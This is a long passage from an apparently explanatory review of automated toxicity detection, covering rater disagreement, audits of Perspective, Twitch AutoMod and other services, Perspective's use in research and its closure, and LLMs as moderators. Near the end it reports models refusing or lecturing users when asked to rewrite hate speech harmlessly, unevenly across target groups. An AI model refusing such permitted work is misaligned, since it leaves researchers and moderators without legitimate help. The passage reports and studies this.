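Another option is to predict the whole distribution of votes. Wulczyn and colleagues did a simple form of this in 2016 by training on vote shares. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) trained a network to predict each rater's vote separately. According to *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), the network then combines these predictions into a majority verdict, and the spread among them measures uncertainty. Across seven tasks, the method did as well as or better than training on majority labels, and its uncertainty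 tracked actual disagreement among raters better than older measures did.

A platform could use that uncertainty to send comments that divide readers to a moderator. But a prediction that 37% of readers would find a comment toxic doesn't show whether those readers include everyone the comment is about, and the moderator still has to keep the comment or remove it.

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) therefore let the operator choose whose judgement counts. Their system, trained on the ratings that Kumar and colleagues collected, combines a language network with the kind of program that recommends films. It predicts how each rater would judge a new comment from the comment's text, the groups the rater belongs to and the rater's past ratings. The operator then specifies the makeup of a jury of twelve, for example six women and six men. The system draws 100 such juries from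 the raters, averages the predicted ratings within each jury and takes the median of the 100 averages as the verdict.

On a scale from 0 to 4, the system's predictions for individual raters were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that predicts one rating for everyone. For Black raters, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given only the raters' groups had an average error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from information about individuals. Members of a group evidently differ too much for any one of them to represent the rest.

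The researchers also asked 18 moderators from Discord, Reddit and Twitch to design juries for an imaginary platform. In the 16 juries they could analyse, the share of non-white members was 2.9 times that among the original raters. On average, these juries reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's verdicts. The reversals tended to be on divisive comments, with pairs of raters disagreeing 46.4% of the time on these and 37.2% of the time on the others.

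Some of those reversals might have occurred even with a jury that resembled the original raters, because the researchers compared two different programs. No one asked a real community whether the new verdicts were better. Gordon and colleagues warn that an operator could pick a prejudiced jury, and that a platform could use juries to avoid taking responsibility for its decisions. The system also needs private information about its raters, such as their sexual orientation.

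### Adjusting the sensitivity

A simpler approach is to let each reader choose a threshold. For each rater, Kumar and colleagues looked for the Perspective threshold that best separated the comments the rater wanted to see from those they didn't. They report that personal thresholds raised accuracy by 86%, from 0.37 with one threshold for everybody to an average of 0.68. Thresholds for demographic groups helped much less, and the best of these, set by age group, reached 0.44.

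The 86% is misleading because the shared threshold was a very poor one. The researchers chose it to maximise F1, which led it to flag at least two thirds of the comments, and only 35% of its flags were right. Dropping all the flags would turn the wrong ones into correct verdicts and the right ones into errors. If the threshold flagged a share *f* of the comments, accuracy without any flags would be

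0.37 + (0.65 − 0.35)*f*

With *f* between two thirds and 1, this comes to between 0.57 and 0.67, so flagging nothing would have done almost as well as personal thresholds. Kumar and colleagues also do not report testing the personal thresholds on new comments. With only about 20 comments per person, a threshold can fit chance patterns. For 21.6% of raters, the best threshold was zero, which hides everything.

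In *Beyond a Global Norm*, Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues (2026) tried to adapt a language model's own answers to each user's sensitivity. This controls what a chatbot writes instead of which comments a forum hides, but it also requires an estimate of what each person finds toxic. The researchers started from users' ratings of earlier chatbot answers. For each of six categories, such as insult and threat, they estimated a user's sensitivity as

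Σ *dᵢtᵢ* / Σ *dᵢ*

where *tᵢ* is Perspective's score for answer *i*, and *dᵢ* runs from 0 for an answer the user rated perfect to 1 for one the user rated worst.

They then compared seven ways of adjusting the model on 200 prompts, measuring the distance between the Perspective scores of each new answer and those of the answer the user had liked best. All seven reduced this distance, by 28% to 47%. Adding a safety instruction and three examples to the prompt reduced it most. But the improvements from this method matched users' individual sensitivities little better than chance, so it seems to have mainly made the answers milder for everyone. Four methods that did target individual sensitivities reduced the distance by 29% to 35%.

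The sensitivity estimate is questionable because someone who gives every answer the same middling rating gets a "sensitivity" equal to the average toxicity of the answers they happened to see. Diaconescu and colleagues acknowledge that the profiles may reflect which answers users saw, as well as Perspective's biases, and they did not ask users whether the profiles were right.

Written instructions avoid the need to guess. The system in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (Zhang, Zhang and Mi, 2025) lets users block or unblock a kind of content by changing the instructions to a general model. Communities could do the same with their rules, but language models struggled to enforce community-specific rules in recent work cited by *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)* (2026).

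### One standard or several

A common standard treats the same words the same way wherever they appear, and people can know the rule before they write. It can also protect the people a comment attacks, whereas a personal filter hides abuse only from the person who sets it, and everyone else can still read it and join in. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) lists further objections to personal filters: they move responsibility from platforms to users, may fragment shared norms, and can let through illegal content. Many readers also see toxicity as more than personal taste. When raters in the study by Kumar and colleagues did not want to see a comment, they said 70% of the time that it should not be online at all.

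The case against a common standard is that somebody has to decide what counts as toxic. If the majority decides, small groups have little influence even over how comments about themselves are judged. Communities also have their own rules. Research on moderators' removals in a hundred large Reddit communities found some norms that applied across most of the site, some shared by a group of communities, and some that existed in only one.

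General standards can also miss harm that outsiders don't recognise. In *Harm is not Universal*, Xu, Thieme and colleagues (2026) worked with disability experts to write guidelines for two communities, people with dwarfism and people who are blind or have low vision. Judged by these guidelines on 2,400 AI-generated images, existing systems had F1 scores of 0.32 and 0.37, worse than random guessing. Classifying images is a different task, but a text classifier could fail in the same way if its raters had never encountered a stereotype.

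A platform could apply one standard everywhere without simply following the majority, though, for example by giving more weight to the judgement of the people a comment targets. Data on who disagrees can't show whose view should prevail, and Xu and Jurgens (2026) note in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on rater disagreement, that most fairness evaluations describe differences without defining what would be fair.

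The findings of Sap and colleagues suggest that flexibility is safer for swearing than for anti-Black posts. Disagreement about swearing correlated with traditional values, and a forum can let its members decide how much swearing they want to see with little harm. But disagreement about anti-Black posts correlated with racist beliefs, so a threshold set to suit members who hold those beliefs would let through the abuse that the common standard is meant to stop. A shared minimum standard for attacks on groups, with local choice about swearing and rudeness, therefore seems more defensible than a single threshold for everything or complete personal choice.

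### Close to the threshold

Disagreement among readers also affects how to interpret a verdict that changes after a small edit. In Kumar and colleagues' 800-comment pilot, agreement among raters was 90% for comments that Perspective scored below 0.1, 65% for those between 0.5 and 0.6, and 80% for those above 0.9. Comments near a typical threshold thus often divide people, and a second panel of raters might well reverse their human labels.

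The harm from a changed verdict also depends on how divided the readers are. Suppose an edit makes a classifier let through a comment that it had flagged as toxic. If six of ten readers call the comment toxic, the number of readers the classifier contradicts rises from four to six, but if nine do, it rises from one to nine. An attack success rate counts each case as one success, so it can make a classifier look more fragile than it would seem to readers. Researchers could check this by reporting success rates separately for divided and undivided comments.

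When readers disagree about a comment, either verdict may be defensible, but the score should stay nearly the same if a typing error changes one letter, because those readers would mostly keep their opinions. Disagreement among readers also can't explain why the scores of the misspelt insults from 2017 dropped so steeply.

Some errors on unaltered text are equally clear. Kumar and colleagues examined 100 comments that Perspective had scored far higher than the raters did, and 82% of them contained swearing that the raters did not consider toxic.

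## 2023 to 2026: audits of deployed services and the end of Perspective

Most of the faults described so far were found in Perspective or in classifiers that researchers trained themselves, and other companies might have avoided them. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five services that any website can connect to: Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation endpoint and Perspective. They sent the services more than five million queries between March and August 2024, using texts from four collections.

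Two of the collections focus on implicit hate. ToxiGen contains statements GPT-3 generated, and SBIC (the Social Bias Inference Corpus) contains posts people wrote. The other two, Civil Comments and HateXplain, contain more explicit abuse. The researchers balanced hateful and harmless texts in each collection. For three of the collections, the table gives the percentage of hateful texts that each service missed and the percentage of harmless texts that it flagged.

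| Service | ToxiGen, missed | ToxiGen, wrongly flagged | SBIC, missed | SBIC, wrongly flagged | Civil Comments, missed | Civil Comments, wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 52 | 7 | 25 | 13 | 8 | 8 |
| Google | 36 | 39 | 22 | 50 | 2 | 58 |
| Microsoft | 64 | 16 | 42 | 32 | 28 | 20 |
| OpenAI | About 54 | 6 | 53 | 9 | 26 | 17 |
| Perspective | 75 | 1 | 55 | 22 | 21 | 3 |

The paper gives 33% for OpenAI's misses on ToxiGen, but the accuracy it reports for the same test implies about 54%.

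Every service missed far more hate in the two implicit collections than in Civil Comments. Google missed the least in those two collections, but only because it flagged so much text, hateful or not. Of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, half of them harmless, it flagged 385.

Perspective missed three quarters of the hate in ToxiGen, yet its AUC there was 83%, so it usually scored a hateful statement above a harmless one. Much of the problem was therefore that the threshold was too high to catch hate without rude words. A site could lower it, but would then flag more harmless comments, and Perspective already flagged 22% of the harmless posts in SBIC.

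Real error rates are probably higher than some of these figures because the researchers excluded any texts from ToxiGen and Civil Comments on which raters disagreed.

### How much one word changes the score

If a service flags more harmless texts about gay people than about other groups, the word "gay" may be responsible, but the texts may also be harder to judge or the labels less accurate. Hartmann and colleagues separated these explanations by changing only the word for the group. They drew up 34 pairs of neutral terms, each matching a marginalised group with a dominant one, and put both terms into the same sentence. For each pair of sentences they calculated

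*s*(dominant group) − *s*(marginalised group)

where *s* is the service's score. A negative result means that the sentence scored as more hateful when it named the marginalised group. The researchers built 25,738 such pairs from the template sentences of Dixon and colleagues, and another 9,190 from posts in HateXplain.

For "gay", the average difference was −0.24. A harmless sentence that scored 0.30 with the dominant term would score about 0.54 with "gay", above a threshold of 0.5. Terms for LGBTQ+ people raised the score on every service and in both sets of sentences. Amazon had the largest differences, for Muslim and Jewish terms, and OpenAI had the smallest overall. Terms for Latino people often scored slightly lower than "white". Jigsaw's researchers had traced the higher scores for identity terms to training data years earlier, but the fault was still present in services from four companies.

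Swapping words can detect only the effect of the words the researchers chose. Google often flagged harmless text about Muslims, but swapping in a Muslim term did not raise its scores much. The researchers suspect that related words such as "Islam", which were not among the swapped terms, caused the flags.

### Counter-speech and reclaimed slurs

The four collections don't label counter-speech or reclaimed slurs, so the audit has no error rates for them. Instead, two of the researchers read 928 false positives and 1,086 misses from ToxiGen and HateXplain and sorted them by probable cause. The table shows the percentage of each service's false positives attributed to some of these causes.

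| Service | Counter-speech | Reclaimed slur | Neutral mention of a group | Hateful after all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 9 | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Google | 9 | 0 | 18 | 3 |
| Microsoft | 7 | 4 | 27 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 6 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Perspective | 9 | 0 | 6 | 13 |

A service with a zero in this table may still handle reclaimed slurs poorly. Perspective misjudged 72% of the reclaimed-slur cases in HateCheck in 2020, and in this audit 23% of its false positives fell into a separate category for slurs. The percentages also depend on how much counter-speech the collections contain, so they show that all five services still make these mistakes but not how often.

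The researchers attributed 19% to 28% of the misses to implicit hate, depending on the service, but at most 4% to negation and at most 3% to unusual spelling. This is weak evidence that the services can recognize disguised words, because nobody chose these collections to test for them. But it suggests that a service that fixed all its spelling problems would still miss most of the hate it misses now.

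The researchers also estimated how much each word contributed to a misclassification by hiding words and measuring how the score changed. Words such as "gay" and "jews" raised the scores of harmless texts, while words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" lowered the scores of hateful ones, much as adding friendly words did in the 2018 experiments.

### Twitch's AutoMod

These five services return a score and leave the decision to the website. AutoMod, a tool on the live video site Twitch, instead holds back chat messages itself before viewers see them. Each streamer can set how strict it is.

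In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested Twitch's AutoMod in channels that nobody else could see. One bot posted messages, a second recorded which of them appeared in the chat, and a third received Twitch's notices of what AutoMod had stopped and why. They used more than 107,000 comments from four collections and posted about 300,000 messages between December 2024 and January 2025.

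With the filters for discrimination and slurs at their strictest setting, AutoMod stopped 22% of the hateful messages and 16% of the harmless ones.

| Collection | Hateful messages stopped | Harmless messages stopped |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning from the Worst* | 41% | 41% |
| SBIC | 19% | 9% |
| ToxiGen | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 6% | 3% |

The first row is the worst result, although it has the highest figure for hate. Annotators wrote those entries to fool a classifier, often in pairs that differ by a few words, and AutoMod stopped the same share of hateful and harmless ones, which is no better than chance. In the last row, it let through 94% of the hate. Settings stricter than the lowest active level improved its performance by only 1.1%.

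Viewers may have seen less of the hate than these figures suggest, because some messages reached neither the second bot nor the third. Most of these contained slurs, and the researchers suspect that Twitch removes such messages across the site before AutoMod receives them. In their separate tests of each filter, 54.8% of the hateful messages about sex, gender or sexuality reached neither bot. AutoMod's recall for that category was 17.5%, so it can't have counted the missing messages as caught.

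Shukla and colleagues took 110 hateful messages that AutoMod had let through, none of which contained a slur, and replaced the name of the group with a slur for it. AutoMod then stopped all 110. It was right to block the new versions, which people would probably find worse, but the originals were already hateful and AutoMod had not stopped them without a slur.

Twitch's guidelines allow sensitive words in an empowering or friendly sense "when such intent is clear". To test whether AutoMod allows such uses, the researchers chose 20 sensitive phrases that were not slurs and had GPT-4o use them in harmless statements, such as educational ones. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these statements at a medium setting and 98.5% at the strictest. Because a language model wrote the statements from just 20 phrases, the figures don't measure how often Twitch blocks real users who speak this way, but they are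 good evidence that AutoMod can block a harmless statement because it contains a sensitive phrase.

AutoMod also seems to judge each message alone. It stopped 35 of 100 hateful messages, and it stopped the same 35 when the researchers mixed in 100 harmless ones. This test is limited because unrelated messages don't form a conversation, but reordering the messages never changed a result either. Altered spelling still got past AutoMod too. For 50 sensitive phrases, the share it recognised fell from 100% to as little as 4%, depending on the kind of edit, though it recognised nearly every version of the most notorious racial slur.

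Twitch has to check messages within moments. AutoMod is not a channel's only protection, because streamers can also add their own lists of blocked words. AutoMod is more adjustable than the moderation tools most platforms offer, which is partly why the researchers were able to audit it.

### One day on Twitter

Both audits used texts from collections with plenty of hate, so their results cannot be used to estimate how many errors a classifier would make on an ordinary day. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead sampled at random from all the tweets posted on 21 September 2022. They drew 20,000 in each of eight languages and 20,000 from each of four countries where most tweets are in English. Three annotators labelled every tweet as hateful, offensive or neither. On average, only 0.7% of the tweets were hateful.

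The researchers measured performance by average precision. They ranked the tweets from highest score to lowest, calculated the precision at each hateful tweet, and averaged the results. A perfect classifier gets 100%, and a random order gets about the percentage of tweets that are hateful. Across all models and samples, average precision was 9.4% on the random tweets, compared with 40% on older research collections and 87.2% on HateCheck.

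The table gives the average precision, in percent, of Perspective's identity attack score for the six languages that HateCheck covers. The last column gives the best result that a publicly available model trained to detect hate speech achieved on the random tweets.

| Language | Perspective, research collections | Perspective, HateCheck | Perspective, random tweets | Best public model, random tweets |
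|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 18.7 | 89.6 | 10.2 | 5.8 |
| English | 58.9 | 95.1 | 10.1 | 9.0 |
| French | 40.1 | 96.9 | 37.7 | 16.0 |
| German | 53.6 | 96.0 | 18.8 | 19.3 |
| Portuguese | 30.9 | 94.6 | 14.5 | 3.1 |
| Spanish | 50.9 | 96.0 | 34.1 | 11.6 |

HateCheck scores hardly predict these results. Perspective scored about the same on HateCheck in English and French, but on random tweets its result was nearly four times as high in French as in English.

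Some of the fall from 87.2% to 9.4% occurs because hateful posts are much rarer among the tweets. In the English version of HateCheck, 69% of the cases are hateful, so even a random order would score about 69%, compared with 0.7% on the tweets. Precision falls for the same reason. A classifier with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% would have a precision of only 11% on these tweets, even if it judged individual posts as well as before. The result on random tweets is still the relevant one for moderators, because they have to work with the mixture that people actually post.

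Rarity is only part of the explanation. Among the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample, the researchers found that 32.3% were offensive but not hateful, the same confusion that Davidson and colleagues reported in 2017. This confusion causes more false positives in a random sample, where offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones by between 2.5 and 19 to one. Other high-scoring tweets quoted someone else's hate or were replies that nobody could judge without the earlier tweet.

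Classifiers also had trouble with targets that older collections rarely cover. Up to 66% of the hate in a sample targeted political groups, as in "Greens are vermin", and political hate was over-represented among the tweets the models missed. Models did better in languages whose research collections more closely matched the targets of real hate (correlation 0.76). The amount of training data had no significant effect.

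That correlation rests on only 12 samples, and other differences between them may contribute. India had the best result, at 42.9%, but it also had the most hate, at 1.7% of tweets, which by itself raises average precision. Some of the misses also depend on how hate speech is defined. Many definitions do not list political views as a protected characteristic, and a classifier trained on one of them would be correct to treat "Greens are vermin" as an insult rather than hate speech.

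Tonneau and colleagues also calculated that moderators would have to review at least 10% of all tweets, or 5.1 million a day in English, to catch more than 80% of the hateful ones. At the average rate of hate, a moderator would read about 18 tweets for every hateful one. Reviewing only 1% of tweets would catch 20% to 40% of the hateful ones in most samples.

These estimates are rough because the samples contain few hateful tweets, from 31 for Kenya to 430 for India. Platforms also have private classifiers, user reports and account information, which could reduce the work. The two general language models in the test were small and dated from 2024, so their poor results are weak evidence of how the LLM judges of 2026 perform.

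### Scores as measurements

Researchers who score millions of texts with a classifier can't correct its mistakes the way a moderator reading a flagged comment can, so the mistakes become part of their findings.

The best-known example of such use is *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), a test for language models. The researchers chose 100,000 sentences from web pages by Perspective score, taking 25,000 from each quarter of the scale. They cut each sentence in half and had a language model continue the first half 25 times. Perspective then scored the continuations, and anything above 0.5 counted as toxic. Even when the first half was harmless, GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation half the time.

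The researchers compared Perspective with their own judgement on two samples of 100 texts. They agreed with it on 88% of the web texts but only 80% of the texts written by GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model. Perspective was trained on comments written by people, so it may be less reliable on text written by a model.

Developers soon used Perspective both to clean a model's training data and to check the result. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) trained several versions of a language model on web text after removing documents that Perspective scored above a set threshold. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the documents. The model trained on them had a 41% chance of producing at least one toxic continuation of a toxic prompt, compared with 87% for the model trained on unfiltered text.

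Human raters also found the continuations less toxic after filtering, so the improvement was partly real. But after the strongest measures, raters judged most of the continuations that still scored above 0.75 to be harmless. Of the continuations from the strictest version that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". As a model produces less toxic text, false positives will make up a growing share of what Perspective flags, and a developer who keeps trying to lower the score will increasingly remove harmless text.

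Filtering also made the model worse at predicting text. Its errors increased more on text about actresses than about actors, and more on tweets in African American English than on tweets in English associated with white users. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) reports the same problem with African American English for several methods of reducing toxicity, and traces it to biased toxicity data. The false positives that once kept people's comments off news sites can therefore also make language models worse at understanding those people.

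Perspective's scores could also mislead researchers about whether the model treated dialects equally. When Welbl and colleagues used tweets as prompts, the filtered model had a 22% chance of producing text that Perspective classified as toxic after tweets in African American English, and a 14% chance after the other tweets. Human raters found similar levels of toxicity in both groups, though they judged only 100 samples from each.

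### The same prompts, rescored

Perspective's scores for a given text also changed over time because Jigsaw kept retraining the model. In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* with Perspective for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). The number of prompts scoring above 0.5 had fallen from 21,744 in 2020 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, though the paper reports 49%. Of the 25,000 full sentences that had scored 0.75 or more, about 5,000 still did.

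The lower scores are not necessarily less accurate. Jigsaw had since replaced the whole model, and some of the prompts that no longer scored as toxic may have been false positives in 2020. Nobody asked human raters to check. Researchers mistakenly kept comparing new scores with old ones as if the same model had produced them.

A team that publishes a new method for making language models less toxic may take the results for older methods from earlier papers. If Perspective has become more lenient since then, the new method will look better even if it changes nothing. Rescoring one method, published only months earlier, lowered the average of its highest score per prompt from 33.2% in the original paper to 23.6%.

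Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the outputs of 37 language models in HELM, a public ranking that Stanford researchers had been running for about six months. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd because its share of toxic outputs fell from 10.7% to 9.0%.

The number of changed ranks overstates the effect. Many models had nearly the same score, so a small change in score could move one past several others, and only three models moved by more than three places. The least toxic models stayed near the top, but a buyer comparing two models in the middle of the list could easily have chosen the wrong one.

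Jigsaw ran a mailing list for announcing changes, but it warned that it could not notify users of every update. The researchers recommended that developers number their versions, and that authors publish their models' outputs with the date they scored them. They suggested that the organisers of a growing ranking score a fixed set of texts whenever a new model joins, and rescore everything if those scores have changed.

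### What researchers built on Perspective

*Bye Bye Perspective API*, a 2026 review by Hartmann and colleagues, is the fullest account of this dependence. They found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective and sorted them by purpose.

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| A classifier to test or compare with others | 83 |
| Scoring the output of language models | 61 |
| Measuring online behaviour in social science | 50 |
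| Filtering training data | 29 |
| Criticism of Perspective itself | 18 |

So 140 of the papers used the score as a tool rather than studying it. The review does not estimate how many of them reached a wrong conclusion, and some conclusions would hold despite large errors. For example, if a classifier overrates all of a forum's comments by the same amount, a researcher can still detect a rise in toxicity from one year to the next. Errors matter most when they differ between the groups or periods being compared.

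According to the review, Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and its English equivalent 0.97, and it rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. On tweets by members of the US Congress, its F1 against human judgements of incivility was no higher than 0.33 at any threshold. One group of researchers also found that Perspective read only the first 501 characters of a text, so a long post that turned abusive after that point could score as harmless. Jigsaw's documentation did not mention this limit.

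The published definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make someone leave, but the instructions let raters label a comment toxic if either was true. A rude remark that would drive nobody away could therefore count as toxic in the training data.

Hartmann and colleagues are most concerned about circular use. Some researchers trained a model on data labeled with Perspective's scores, then used Perspective again to grade the model. If Perspective wrongly treats "gay" as a sign of toxicity, a model that learns to avoid the word will get a better grade. A test that uses only Perspective can't reveal this error, but human ratings can, as they did at DeepMind.

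### The end of Perspective

Researchers still had good reasons to choose Perspective. It was always free, covered 18 languages and usually returned results within a tenth of a second. On the random tweets in *HateDay*, it outperformed the public research models in every language except German, although one trained on Nigerian tweets clearly beat it in Nigeria. Tonneau and colleagues suggest that Jigsaw built Perspective to work on unfamiliar text, while academic developers aimed for good results on their own datasets.

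Jigsaw was also unusually open for a company. It published descriptions of its models, advice on thresholds, and much of the data that other researchers trained on. It published its findings on bias involving identity terms, and later ran a public competition to reduce that bias. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that this openness is one reason so many of Perspective's faults are known, and that its closed competitors may be no better.

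Jigsaw says it decided to close Perspective because advances in AI have left "less demand for a standalone tool specific to this area" and because it wants to work on other problems. It stopped accepting requests for access in February 2026 and is not helping users move to another service, though it notes that Perspective inspired various tools that are still available.

The closure means that websites will have to find a new classifier and choose new thresholds, because a score of 0.8 from one program is not equivalent to 0.8 from another. Researchers will no longer be able to score new text with Perspective, so they will have no way to get comparable scores for a 2027 language model they want to add to a ranking based on *RealToxicityPrompts*. A social scientist who has tracked a forum with Perspective since 2018 will have to end the series or start again with a different classifier.

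Even before the closure, researchers could not repeat a study exactly, because Jigsaw did not offer access to old versions. A researcher who repeated a 2020 study in 2025 would have used a different model under the same name. Until the end of 2026, researchers can still compare the texts in a study fairly by rescoring them all at once, as Pozzobon and colleagues did.

To preserve some of that possibility, Hartmann and colleagues had Perspective score 77 collections between May and August 2026 and published the results for 5.9 million texts. The archive includes *RealToxicityPrompts*, *HateDay* and nearly two million entries from Civil Comments. It contains scores and identifiers but not the texts themselves, so it becomes less useful if the original collections disappear. The scores come only from the final version of Perspective, so they don't show how an earlier version would have scored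 the same texts.

Researchers could still use the archive to connect old results with new ones. They could run a replacement classifier on the archived texts, see where its scores differ from Perspective's, and adjust for those differences when they continue an older series. This would work best for texts similar to the archived ones. They would still need human labels to determine which classifier was right.

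The obvious replacements for Perspective share some of its weaknesses. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data, and its documentation warns that it treats swearing as toxic regardless of the writer's tone. But its model is public, so researchers can keep a copy and get the same scores years later. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free, like Perspective, but OpenAI can change the model behind it without changing its name. A company that hosts an LLM judge can do the same. The judge's ratings also depend on the wording of the prompt, so Hartmann and colleagues ask researchers to publish the prompt and the model's settings.

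## 2023 to 2026: large language models as toxicity judges

Jigsaw had to collect new labels and train a new model to change what Perspective counted as toxic, whereas the operator of an LLM judge only has to edit a paragraph of instructions. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) contains two such paragraphs for hate speech. Under the permissive one, a model removes only content that explicitly dehumanises people because of a protected characteristic, and leaves up slurs without that intent. Under the strict one, it removes slurs and anything that could be considered disrespectful, "regardless of intent". A reclaimed slur should therefore stay up under the first policy and come down under the second, but a classifier trained on one set of labels could get at most one of these decisions right.

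An LLM judge can also take the whole thread as input, and it was trained on far more text than any toxicity dataset contains. This helps it interpret misspellings and allusions, although models still missed many of the altered Chinese sentences that people could read. But its judgment depends on the wording of the prompt, the model used, and that model's threshold for toxicity.

### Models that apply a written policy

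Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested general models on a real platform's rules. They collected 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky and labelled them by hand under Bluesky's policy. They then gave the models the policy, about 3,000 words in full, and compared the results with the labels from Bluesky's moderation service. The table covers 1,000 posts drawn at random. The researchers judged 2.7% of these unsafe.

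| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's service | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Bluesky's service flagged no safe posts in this sample but missed nearly nine in ten unsafe ones. Gemini 3.5 found two thirds of the unsafe posts, though almost half of the posts it flagged were safe. The sample contained only about 27 unsafe posts, so the ranking of the four models is uncertain, but the gap between them and Bluesky's service is very unlikely to be due to chance. Google and OpenAI have since released newer models.

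The result is weaker evidence about toxicity specifically, because "unsafe" also covers pornography, gore and self-harm, and many of the posts include images. Bluesky relies on human moderators to label rudeness, intolerance and threats, so for those posts the models were compared with staff who cannot review everything.

With only a short description of each label, the models flagged far more posts than the researchers did. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. Llama Guard, a model specially trained to detect unsafe content, had an F1 of only 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was built from, and the full policy did not close the gap. Presumably its training on a fixed list of harms kept it from applying a different one.

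A specially trained model can still be flexible. *CoPE* (2025) presents a small model trained to label text by whatever policy it receives. On its developers' own test set, its F1 for hate speech was 91%, compared with 87% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model with several successors. On Ethos, a public collection with a differently worded policy, both scored 84%. The Ethos result is probably a better guide to how the small model would do elsewhere.

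Platforms can also explain their rules through past decisions. With well-chosen examples instead of written rules, Gemini 3.5 did about as well on the random Bluesky posts (0.59) but took about three times as much time and money. *Case as Judge* (2026) proposes a system in which moderators change the policy by editing a library of decided cases, without retraining the model or rewriting its instructions.

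In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) gave past moderation decisions to Jev and Laya, two models that read instructions like an LLM but return only a choice or a number. The decisions generally helped Jev identify which rule a post had broken. They often changed how many posts Laya flagged without making it better at telling violations from harmless posts.

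### Comparisons with trained classifiers

General models now match or beat trained classifiers on many test sets without being trained on the labels. In *Toxicity in Twitch Chats*, Fuchs, Rupp and colleagues (2026) gave Twitch's definitions of harmful messages to Phi-4, a fairly small Microsoft model from 2024. On 5,000 English messages from a public collection, Phi-4 had an F1 of 94.5%, compared with 92.3% for a network that other researchers had trained to detect toxicity. The best models of 2026 also did far better on HateCheck than Perspective had in 2020.

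Fuchs and colleagues also had three people judge 100 Twitch messages, half of which Phi-4 had flagged. Both the raters and the model had the previous ten seconds of chat as context. Phi-4 agreed with the raters about as much as they agreed with one another, with averages of 0.53 and 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement, though the sample was small.

Phi-4 took about 306 hours to label 20 million Twitch messages on four graphics processors, or roughly 18 messages a second. *ToxiTwitch* (Ansari, Martin and Mashhadi, 2026) reports that Twitch users write more than 29 billion messages a year. At Phi-4's speed, Twitch would need about 200 of these processors to keep up with its average traffic.

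A language model's general knowledge doesn't cover the private language of small communities. Twitch users write with emotes, which are small named pictures, and many channels have their own. Ansari and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B, a small Meta model from 2024, to explain emotes. It correctly explained 93 of 100 used across Twitch, but could describe only 23% of those from one channel and 20% from another. More than 80% of the emotes in those channels' comments were channel-specific. A newer or larger model may explain more of them, but channels can still add new emotes after it is trained.

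The evidence that large language models improve on earlier classifiers is weakest for ordinary traffic. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) enlarged the single-day Twitter sample to 540,000 hand-labelled tweets and tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on it. Much like Perspective and the trained classifiers, the model found a large share of the hateful tweets only at very low precision. On average across eight languages, only 0.29% of the tweets were hateful, which makes high precision hard to reach.

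GPT-5.1 also returned only a yes or a no for each tweet, so moderators couldn't use its answers to decide where to start. The trained classifiers returned scores, and about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores, so moderators could start with those. OpenAI has since released newer models, but in the tests by Paschalides and colleagues, even GPT-6 Sol did much worse on ordinary comments than on HateCheck.

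### Words around the comment

Prompt text that has nothing to do with toxicity can still change a model's verdict on a comment. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) instructed four language models to answer as people of 16 personality types. The choice of type changed which texts the models labeled as hate speech, and Qwen2.5-7B's labels varied substantially from one type to another. A moderator would have no reason to assign a personality type, but might well add a harmless-looking sentence about the forum's audience without testing its effect.

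In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) added signs of the speaker's ethnicity to texts, either by stating it or through dialect. All four models tested reversed some of their verdicts, though larger models were more stable. Not every reversal is a mistake, because human raters also judged tweets differently in 2019 when they knew the writer's likely dialect or race. But the models reversed a larger share of verdicts for some ethnicities than for others.

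Some models also refuse to work with hateful text. Fuchs and colleagues chose Phi-4 partly because it is less likely to refuse. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to rewrite hate speech as harmless text. The models refused or lectured the user in 3% to 32% of cases, more often for some target groups than for others.

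### Quoting hate to oppose it

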